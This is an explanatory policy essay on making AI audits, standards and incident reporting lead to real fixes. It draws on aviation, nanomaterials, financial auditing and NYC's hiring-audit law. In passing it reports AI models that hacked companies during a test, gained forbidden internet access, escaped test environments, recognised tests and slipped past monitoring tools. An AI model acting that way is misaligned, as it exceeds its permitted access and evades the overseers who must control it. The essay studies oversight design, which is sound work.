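More standards will not necessarily be easier to rely on. Drawing on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards, Schiff (2026) argues in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* that many overlap, leaving companies unsure which to adopt. Most are voluntary, so a company can choose the ones it already meets and advertise that it meets them.

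Schiff distinguishes process standards, such as a requirement that a company assess its software's effects on human rights, from outcome standards, such as a maximum error rate. Assessors can verify compliance with a process standard more easily, but the company may treat the process as a formality. Outcome standards give companies more freedom over their methods, but they can be hard to audit, and companies may game the measure.

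A process can become superficial. The supplier of the hospital's chatbot, for example, could hold a risk meeting every month, keep excellent minutes and never change the product. An assessor would learn more by asking for an example of a meeting that delayed a release than by checking that the minutes exist.

The number of standards is a weaker argument. Schiff cites research that identified over 250 technical standards in a single laptop, yet laptops still work. Many of those standards do separate jobs, and a plug that doesn't fit its socket fails immediately. But two fairness standards can cover the same software and conflict without any visible sign. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025), a paper from an international business organisation, argues the opposite, that standards bring consistency to risk management and assurance, which is true when companies adopt the same ones.

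Schiff's remedies include closer coordination among standards bodies, "living" standards that those bodies can update quickly, and independent accreditation of auditors. Schiff also suggests that organisations settle for a set of standards that is good enough and fits their capacity. A small company is probably better off following one suitable standard properly than collecting five certificates.

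### Crosswalks and mutual recognition

A crosswalk between two frameworks can reduce this duplication. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. Under NIST's framework, for example, an organisation is meant to evaluate fairness and document the results, and AI Verify includes tests and process checks that can help. But neither framework sets a passing score for fairness, so even a perfect match between the two would not establish that a system is fair.

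The individual rows matter more than the number of matches. The comparison below sets ISO/IEC 42001 beside Article 17 of the AI Act.

| Requirement in Article 17 | Nearest requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 | Match | What a certificate holder still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff | Assign and communicate roles and responsibilities for AI | Close | Check that the roles cover the Act's duties |
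| Have procedures for reporting serious incidents to authorities | Plan how to communicate incidents to users | Partial | Add the authorities, the Act's definition of a serious incident and its deadlines |
| Have a strategy for following the Act's conformity assessment procedures | None specific to the Act | None | Write one |

Both texts in the partial match are about communicating incidents, so keyword-matching software might mark them as equivalent. But a company that followed only the ISO control could tell every customer about a serious failure without notifying the regulator.

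Each row of a crosswalk should also show which framework's evidence can count under the other, because evidence for a strict requirement will usually satisfy a looser one, but evidence for the looser one may not satisfy the strict one. Someone should recheck the rows when a new version of either framework comes out.

Mutual recognition goes further, because one authority agrees to accept assessments made under another's system. For example, between 2017 and 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration assessed the inspectorates of EU countries one by one before relying on their inspections of medicine factories, and each side kept the right to inspect a factory itself. The two sides recognised each other's competence to inspect, but did not agree to approve each other's medicines.

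Article 39 of the AI Act similarly allows assessment bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of European ones if they meet equivalent requirements. The comparison with medicines is imperfect because factory inspectors on both sides of the Atlantic apply similar manufacturing rules that they have used for decades, while AI assessors are still deciding what to test.

In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean national AI institutes ran a joint pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For mutual recognition, the most useful result from such a test would be how often independent testers agree about the same response, because a shared overall score can be misleading.

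Two institutes can report the same failure rate while disagreeing about which responses are unsafe. Suppose each grades the same 200 responses and marks 20 as unsafe, so both report a failure rate of 10%. If they marked the same 20, either could probably rely on the other. If no response was marked by both, they disagree about 40 responses. Their overall agreement is then 80%, slightly below the 82% or so expected if each had picked 20 responses at random. Institutes should therefore publish results for individual test items where it is safe to do so, as well as the total.

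### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation provides a well-documented case of a regulator relying too heavily on a manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any official could, but they depend on the manufacturer for their salaries.

Two official inquiries examined how this kind of reliance worked for the 737 MAX before its two crashes. Both focused on MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input.

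In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported that the FAA had inadequate awareness of the MCAS software. Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function in its certification documents, and did not update them as the design changed. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees per activation. A finding about the earlier design was therefore a poor basis for approving the later one, which could move the stabiliser about four times as far.

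The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's September 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the plane's MCAS flight-control software activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA. The committee also found that, in some cases, Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about problems and did not pass them on.

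The error spread abroad because other countries relied heavily on the FAA's certification. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and the EU's aviation agency carried out its own design review before letting it fly again. An authority that recognises foreign certificates should keep the power to suspend recognition quickly and to carry out its own review.

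AI auditing is most like the 737 MAX case when an auditor accepts the developer's test results and cannot see the ones the developer left out. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking for a complete list of tests, including failed and abandoned ones, and by speaking to the people who ran them.

AI differs from aviation in the regulator's power and in the object being certified. The FAA had detailed technical rules and had to approve the aircraft before airlines could fly it. No American authority has to approve a frontier model before release, so there is often no official certificate to rely on. An approved aircraft design also stays much the same from one flight to the next, whereas a model's behaviour can change with its instructions and the tools a customer connects to it. A single type certificate, however careful, would therefore cover less of what matters for a model than for an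 aircraft.

### A shared measurement and a shared format

Faveri and colleagues look for lessons in older attempts at interoperability. The clearest success they describe is NanoDefine, an EU-funded project that helped laboratories apply a common definition of a nanomaterial.

In 2011 the European Commission recommended classifying a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions, but nobody had a validated way to measure this. Two laboratories testing the same powder with different instruments might count 520 and 480 particles in that range out of 1,000. The first would classify the powder as a nanomaterial and the second would not, so a regulator could not safely rely on either result.

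NanoDefine's 29 partners, from 11 countries, evaluated more than 40 measurement methods, wrote 23 standard operating procedures and built a software tool that helped users choose a method and interpret the result. Hundreds of organisations have used the tool. When the Commission revised its definition of a nanomaterial in 2022, the project's framework could accommodate the change.

Many AI definitions still lack an agreed measure, as the 2011 nanomaterial definition did. California's "materially increased catastrophic risk" is one example. Under the NanoDefine approach, several laboratories would test the same model, compare their results and write down the steps that made those results agree.

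A method like NanoDefine's would be harder to develop for AI. A model's score depends on the prompts and tools used in the test, and some models can recognise a test, whereas a particle has a size whether or not anyone measures it and doesn't react to the microscope. NanoDefine also took years, and if an AI method took as long, developers would have replaced the models it was designed for before it was ready.

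The cautionary case is INSPIRE, a 2007 EU directive that required governments to make their environmental maps and data compatible. Faveri and colleagues call its outcome mixed. By 2023 more than 95% of the required datasets were available through one portal, and shared river data improved flood modelling along the Rhine. But an official evaluation in 2022 found that 35% of the datasets on rivers and lakes were out of date, and mismatched coordinate systems disrupted 20% of cross-border analyses.

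INSPIRE failed where governments met the formal requirement without producing data that others could use. The technical guidelines were not binding, so quality varied. The specifications also suited fixed datasets better than live sensor readings. Greece and Italy kept one system for the EU and another for domestic use, which doubled their maintenance costs. AI developers could similarly keep one set of documents for auditors while their engineers work from another, so an auditor should ask to see the records that staff use every day.

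The agencies behind INSPIRE mostly lacked money, skills or enthusiasm, and few had anything to gain from an inaccurate map, whereas an AI developer may profit from a favourable test result. The funding and training that helped some countries catch up under INSPIRE would therefore not be enough for AI. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends building trust through verification rather than goodwill, which suits a field where developers may have this incentive.

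### Who checks the auditors

Few buyers can judge an auditor's competence themselves, but they can rely on accreditation, which is formal confirmation that an auditor or testing body is competent and independent. Under a 2008 regulation, each EU country has one national accreditation body. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/375* (2026) concerns the harmonised standards for accreditation. For AI management systems, the 2025 standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

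Officially approved assessors can still interpret the same rule differently. European governments designate "notified bodies" to assess medical devices. NSF's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) reports that these bodies had interpreted some requirements inconsistently, including those on completion times and recertification. The European Commission responded in May 2026 with uniform procedures. GMP Publishing's *EU Commission Implementing Regulation on QM and Conformity Assessment Activities* adds that the rules take effect in February 2027 and that notified bodies must publish annual reports on their activities from 2028.

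AI assessors could diverge more than medical device assessors did. The medical device rules addressed differences in procedure among bodies that already knew what kinds of product they were assessing, but two AI assessors might follow the same procedures and still choose different tests for deception.

Financial auditing has a stronger form of supervision. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, examining selected audits to check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

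An equivalent body for AI could reopen a sample of audits and check whether the auditor had seen enough to reach its conclusion. It would have less to compare, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, while its financial counterpart oversees audits of thousands of companies under established accounting rules. An audit firm that lost one frontier developer as a client might lose much of its income, which gives it a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to the risks of having the audited company pay and to the alternatives. If every developer contributed to a public fund and an independent body paid the auditors from it, an auditor's findings would have less influence on whether it got its next contract.

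Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, will be the first regular use of these arrangements in American frontier AI law. Other states, insurers and customers will probably want to rely on the results. They should check the auditor's qualifications and financial ties as well as its conclusion, and remember that the audit tests compliance with the Illinois law.

### When a finding should expire

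An annual audit can become badly out of date before the next one. If an Illinois auditor finishes work on 1 March 2028 and the developer releases a new model on 2 March, customers could use that model for almost a year before an auditor examines it. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have the same weakness over a longer period, although surveillance visits help.

A fixed expiry date is simple, but it applies equally to findings that stay valid for years and those that suddenly become invalid. A better approach combines a final date with the kind of expiry conditions Brundage and colleagues propose, as in this illustration for an audit completed on 1 March 2028.

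| Event | Findings that should lapse | Findings that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Results of tests on the earlier version | The anonymous channel for staff concerns works |
| The developer gives the model access to the internet | Conclusions about what the model could do without it | Results that do not depend on the model's tools |
| Someone steals model weights | The weights are secure | The developer tests models before release |
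| The developer replaces its monitoring system | Staff receive alerts within an hour | The published framework contains the required subjects |
| 1 March 2029 arrives | All of them, unless an auditor has renewed them | None |

Expiry conditions work only if the people who rely on the audit learn when one has been met. The developer will usually know first, so the audit contract should require it to tell the auditor within a few days. The auditor can then mark the finding as suspended in a public register, without giving the reason if it is sensitive. An insurer relying on a March report could check the register in June and see that the finding on model weights had been suspended.

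An audit finding that lapsed after every small correction would rarely be in force, because developers constantly alter the software around their models. The auditor should therefore specify in advance which changes would end the finding's validity, for example any further training that alters the result of an agreed set of safety tests by more than a stated margin. After smaller changes, the developer could rerun those tests and send the auditor the results. The auditor would need to repeat some of the tests without warning, since otherwise it would be relying on the developer's word that the finding still held.

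## Deciding who must act on a finding

A finding leads to a repair only if a body with the power to order changes receives it and is required to respond. An insurer that sees a suspended finding in an auditor's register, for example, can refuse to cover the developer but cannot make the developer secure its model weights.

Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such incidents. Prosecution is also difficult, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, and it is hard to say whose intention counts when a model acts by itself.

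### Where the routes end in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act has one route for general-purpose models with systemic risk and another for high-risk systems. The main duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027. California has a single route for frontier models.

| | EU, general-purpose model | EU, high-risk system | California, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report? | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | The Office of Emergency Services |
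| What must the recipient do? | Nothing by a fixed date | Take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission | Review the report |
| What can it demand? | Documents, safeguards, or the model's withdrawal, with fines for refusal | Correction, withdrawal or recall of the product | No repairs. The attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the law |
| Where does the route end? | At the AI Office's discretion | At the product, if the fault lies in the model beneath it | At the review, unless an official decides to pass the report on |

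A single fault can involve both EU routes. Suppose that in 2028 a recruitment tool sold in France rejects older applicants because of a flaw in the general-purpose model beneath it, which a different company built. The tool's provider reports to the French authority, which must tell the Commission and the French bodies that protect fundamental rights. The authority can have the tool corrected or withdrawn, but it has no such power over the model, which may be causing the same fault in 20 other tools. The authority can ask the AI Office for information about the model and should get an answer within 30 days, but the Act does not oblige the AI Office to open a case against the model's provider.

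In California, incident reports go to Cal OES. Its web page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, directs developers and the public to a confidential portal but gives no procedure for what happens after a report is filed. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, makes a false statement or breaks a commitment in its safety framework. If the developer reported on time and followed its framework, the attorney general has no grounds to sue under SB 53, even if the model is still dangerous. The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests and can expect only anonymised, combined information in a yearly summary, which Cal OES must produce from 2027.

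The same cybersecurity centre enrols Californian public bodies for free in a national network for sharing information about cyberattacks. SB 53 does not require the office to use that network for AI incidents. A public hospital could therefore get a prompt warning about a new computer virus but none about an AI model that breaks into hospital networks.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report that Scott Singer led and Ziosi co-wrote, is more hopeful. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while policymakers know too little to write detailed rules, and says the approach empowers government to verify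 companies' claims. ARI has the stronger argument for now, because SB 53 lets officials receive documents but gives them no right to enter a company and check what the documents say.

The Carnegie report is more useful on what California can do without a new law. It lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state handles AI risk for years. Under the law, the office "may" pass reports on, and it could decide in advance when it will. It might assign each report to a named official, require a written decision within ten days, and by default send the attorney general any report that suggests a broken framework commitment. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's writers, has since joined the office, so at least one person there has worked on these questions.

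### Kara's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara (2026) notes in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. The table sorts the brief's seven recommendations by the step each would repair, and its last column lists what a legislature would still have to decide.

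| Recommendation | Step it repairs | What the law would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Report near misses | Learning of the event | How close to harm an event must come |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Learning of the event | Whether an escape that stays inside the developer's own network counts |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Learning of the event | Which penalties a report cancels, and which conduct gets no protection |
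| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Establishing the facts | How a victim can trace an agent to the company running it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Establishing the facts | Which records, and for how long |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Establishing the facts | Who investigates, and who decides that an event is serious enough |
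| Require plans to fix failures, follow-up, and shared lessons | Correcting the fault | Who judges the repair, and who receives the lessons |

The first six of the seven would help an authority find out what happened, but only the last requires anyone to change anything. If a legislature adopted only the first six, records would improve but the models might stay the same.

Whether a near-miss rule works depends partly on who receives the reports. The rule requires companies to report embarrassing events that nobody else may ever discover, and a company that expects a fine will read the definition of a near miss narrowly. American aviation dealt with this by having pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator,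 though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses case studies from nine safety-critical industries to examine, among other questions, whether reports should go to a regulator or a non-regulatory agency.

The idea that incident regimes should cover models still in testing is fairly recent. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classed frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation as "security-critical", but limited its mandatory regime to deployed systems. That regime would probably not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

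### Independent investigation, preserved records and checked repairs

Independent investigation requires the most legislation. The US National Transportation Safety Board decides what its investigations cover, can subpoena records, and publishes its conclusions without the manufacturer's approval. Nobody can use its accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for people to be candid. The board cannot order repairs, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to the recommendations it sends to the department and give reasons for refusing any of them. This duty to respond is the part most worth copying, because it lets an investigator stay separate from the regulator without being ignored.

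Finding investigators would be harder. METR's team of three had to delegate much of its reading to AI agents, and a public board would need its own computing power, models and specialists. The board would also need a workable threshold for opening an investigation. Kara would require investigations of "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses, but California's experience shows that a lot can depend on how such a phrase is interpreted. A threshold based on what the model did, such as leaving its test environment, would be easier to apply early than one based on the damage it caused.

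Investigators also need evidence to be preserved. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the event before anyone secured it. Congress passed a law that year requiring 25-hour recorders.

For AI, the log retention period has to be longer than the delay between an event and its discovery. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face breach to its models 23 days after the first alert in June, so a company that deleted its logs after two weeks would have lost the records of that alert. A 30-day rule would have saved those records but not the ones from May, when staff first noticed models gaining forbidden internet access, at least 50 days before OpenAI made the link. Investigators also need the model itself if they want to test an explanation by running it again. METR could not do this because OpenAI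 had deactivated the main model.

Keeping every record would be expensive, and customers' conversations contain private information that data protection law may require a company to delete. Transcripts of internal tests raise fewer privacy problems. A sensible rule would require developers to keep test transcripts, monitoring alerts and the exact model version for about a year, and to keep customer records for longer than usual only once someone suspects an incident.

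Checking a repair means showing that the failure would recur without it. Suppose a model escaped its test environment in one run out of 200, and the developer then changed the safeguards and recorded 200 runs with no escape. Even if the change had done nothing, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no escapes (0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 600 runs, that chance would fall to about 5%. The checker should also choose some of the test conditions, because a developer can block the one route the model used and leave a similar one open.

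A large developer can already make a repair enforceable in California by writing it into its published framework. But the company decides whether to do so, and no official has to test whether the repair works.

### Three ways to connect authorities

An Illinois auditor might discover in 2028 that a commercial monitoring tool misses one escape attempt in five. Two developers outside the audit might use the same tool. Whether and how they would learn of the finding would depend on which of three designs was in place.

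| Design | What happens to the finding | What the law must provide |
|---|---|---|
| One lead authority | The authority receives it and can order all three developers to fix or replace the tool | Powers to obtain records and order repairs, a deadline for responding, protection from public disclosure, and permission to inform other regulators |
| Several authorities with duties to share | Illinois sends it to the other states, which take it up with the two developers | A duty to send findings by a fixed date, matching confidentiality rules, and a way to decide who leads |
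| A shared clearing house | The two developers receive a warning directly | Protection under competition law, limits on using reports to punish, rules on who may see details, and a duty to alert a regulator to severe dangers |

A lead authority suits a finding that affects several companies, provided the authority gets the full evidence. The version of the federal FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 took this approach. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, the bill would let developers keep sensitive material confidential while giving the regulator unredacted copies, and would exempt assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests. The regulator would still need permission to share what it learned with other regulators, such as one that oversees hospitals.

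Incident reports are harder to keep confidential when several authorities share them. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but that exemption does not bind other states. If California sent a report to a state without a similar rule, a competitor might obtain it there, and developers who expected this would put less in their reports. The sending office needs permission to share, the receiving office needs an equivalent exemption, and both need to know whether the recipient may use the report in a lawsuit. The AI Act partly addresses sharing abroad by letting the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

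Duties to share can also work when several bodies collect reports. The Georgetown research centre CSET proposed a federated system with standardised reports in 2024, before any of the state frontier AI laws existed.

Clearing houses are the quickest way to warn other developers, and the companies already have something like one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the agreement covers vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but that details of its use are unclear. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right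 sets of actors". Without figures on how many warnings members have sent or acted on, outsiders have little reason to rely on the agreement.

Competition law can discourage such sharing, since rivals that exchange information about their products may appear to be colluding. In July, the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill from Schiff and Senator Jim Banks that would permit more information sharing about AI security threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. They also submitted it as an amendment to the 2027 defence bill. According to the text on GovInfo, the amendment takes its definition of competition law from an existing act on sharing cybersecurity information, and was left for possible later consideration.

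A clearing house without legal duties depends on goodwill. After eight years, the founder of the AI Incident Database writes that the effort is probably at an impasse unless companies bring their legal and engineering departments closer together. Engineers may want to publish a failure that lawyers would rather keep quiet.

### One authority or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to compare a central body with several separate ones. They found that a central body would have advantages in political power and efficiency, but that it risked being slow and brittle, and that it would be difficult to persuade many countries to accept strict rules. They thought the effect on "forum shopping", in which governments or companies take an issue to whichever body suits them,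 would depend on the design. They concluded that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist and wanted people to monitor whether the separate bodies organised themselves or fell short.

Later writers favoured combinations of institutions. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify countries' oversight of AI and leave the regulation of companies to each country. Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued in *Global AI Governance* (2024) that strengthening existing institutions and the coordination between them was more realistic than creating a powerful new body.

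ITU warns that incompatible rules raise compliance costs and weaken governance. Under the present rules, a company may have to report one incident to four American offices as well as the AI Office. Regulatory arbitrage is a smaller problem among the three states because their definitions are nearly identical. It is more plausible internationally, where a developer could keep a risky model off the EU market and argue that the Act does not apply.

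Supporters of separate authorities can point to cases in which a second one mattered. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after an event that California considered below its reporting threshold. China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did. Separate authorities can also try different rules. Illinois will be the first state to require yearly audits, starting in 2028, and other states can wait for the results before deciding whether to do the same. If there is only one authority, a single political decision can interrupt its work, as when US officials told the federal AI testing centre to pause its public reports.

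Extra authorities help only if they can reach different conclusions. Alabama's subpoena was useful because it relied on a different power, whereas the offices in California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of an incident.

It is therefore better to centralise information than the power to act. If every authority could read the same register of incidents, one that ignored a report could not prevent the others from responding. The register would need strong security, since it would be an obvious target for hackers. Shared access could also lead each authority to assume that another was handling the case, so one should have to answer within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. The others should be free to act if it does nothing or gives poor reasons.

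### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would examine the models | What would follow | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan released a new summary on 19 November, with the full text to come |
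| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions against third parties | A discussion draft with one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy |

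Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of FRONTIER as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led that version with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (July 2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out an unusually complete process for acting on a finding. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary determination or 90 days after a written finding. Developers that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

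That version sets a deadline for the verifier but not for the Secretary, who could receive a referral and do nothing. Emergency orders would also be available only for a danger of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. The summary's definition of a reportable incident is broader than the state definitions because it includes loss of control and theft of model weights even when no one is injured. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and enforce penalties, but California's Office of Emergency Services could not.

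Congress could also create a conflict over who acts in an emergency. A separate bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order some shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. If both became law as written, a company might not know which department to obey.

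The proposals have changed most in their treatment of state law. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. In a statement published by ArcaMax, ARI's Brad Carson objected that the draft takes the floor set by the states and "turns it into a federal ceiling". The July FRONTIER Act targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws by name and would have barred new state requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues find that none of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

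This preserves a second check, but "stronger" can be hard to judge. A state might require faster reports than the federal regulator but cover fewer kinds of incident. Legislators could avoid having to decide which rule is stronger by keeping both duties and having companies send one report to both governments.

The SAFE bill goes furthest towards requiring someone to act on a finding. Its liability rule would also give victims a claim where federal hacking law has no obvious defendant. Emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so new audit findings may arrive well before Congress decides which office must respond to them.

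### The Paris Call

International commitments are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* explains that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

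An alert under the Call could still be useful if it reached a regulator with power over the model. A French official who learned of a dangerous flaw might alert Canada within hours, and Canada could warn its hospitals. But if the developer were American, neither government could count on the US government to act, and Google and Meta have not promised to send alerts. The signatories could improve the arrangement without a treaty if each named an office to receive alerts, agreed how it would protect confidential details, and committed it to replying within a set number of days.

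## Testing whether the combined system works

A promise to answer an alert within a set number of days covers only one of the five steps in the chain from requirement to correction. If, hypothetically, each step worked 80% of the time, the whole chain would work only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

One step is often much weaker than the rest. In the next example, also invented, four steps each work 90% of the time, but findings reach an authority only 30% of the time.

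| Situation | The four stronger steps | Delivery to an authority | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% each | 30% | 20% |
| Delivery becomes twice as reliable | 90% each | 60% | 39% |
| One stronger step becomes perfect | 100% for one, 90% for the others | 30% | 22% |
| All four stronger steps become perfect | 100% each | 30% | 30% |

Doubling the success rate of the weak step doubles the overall rate, while perfecting a strong step adds about two percentage points. A legislature in this position would gain little by paying for better audits until it had fixed how findings are delivered.

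Multiplying the success rates assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. If every step failed on the same difficult fifth of incidents, a chain of five 80% steps would work 80% of the time. How much the failures overlap cannot be worked out from five separate success rates, so someone has to send test cases through the whole chain.

Shared weaknesses do the most damage when two checks are meant to back each other up. Suppose two auditors look for the same 1,000 faults and each misses 200. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss about 40, or 4%. If they miss the same 200 because both relied on the developer's test results, the second audit finds nothing new and the combined miss rate stays at 20%. In an intermediate case, if neither auditor can detect 100 of the faults and each independently misses a random 100 of the other 900, together they miss about 111.

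### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what happens to an audit requirement when the steps around it are weak. Since July 2023, employers in the city have needed an independent bias audit from the past year to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A tool that selects 40% of men and 20% of women has an impact ratio of 0.5 for women. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign, but Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio.

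For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for these documents in autumn 2023. Acting as job seekers, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The team verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, it found 14 reports and 12 notices.

This does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have withheld an audit, or published it where a job seeker would not find it. Missing notices have another innocent explanation, because employers may send them to candidates by email or post.

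The law's definition makes these explanations hard to tell apart. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

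The published audits reported mostly good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers with poor results may have kept theirs private. The sample also consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of low-paid workers. A later search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024, but finding more reports does not show how many are missing.

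The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, then tested the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), auditors called the city's 311 information line with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that 311 did not record most of the calls as complaints about these tools, and told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

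For the complaints that did arrive, the next step, DCWP's review, was also weak. DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. If one complaint in four arrived and DCWP recognised one problem in 17, fewer than 2% of problems would get through both steps. This figure is only a rough illustration, because it combines two different tests and the state's 17 problems were potential violations, but it suggests why hiring more bias auditors would have achieved little.

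DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to commit to fully investigating the potential violations.

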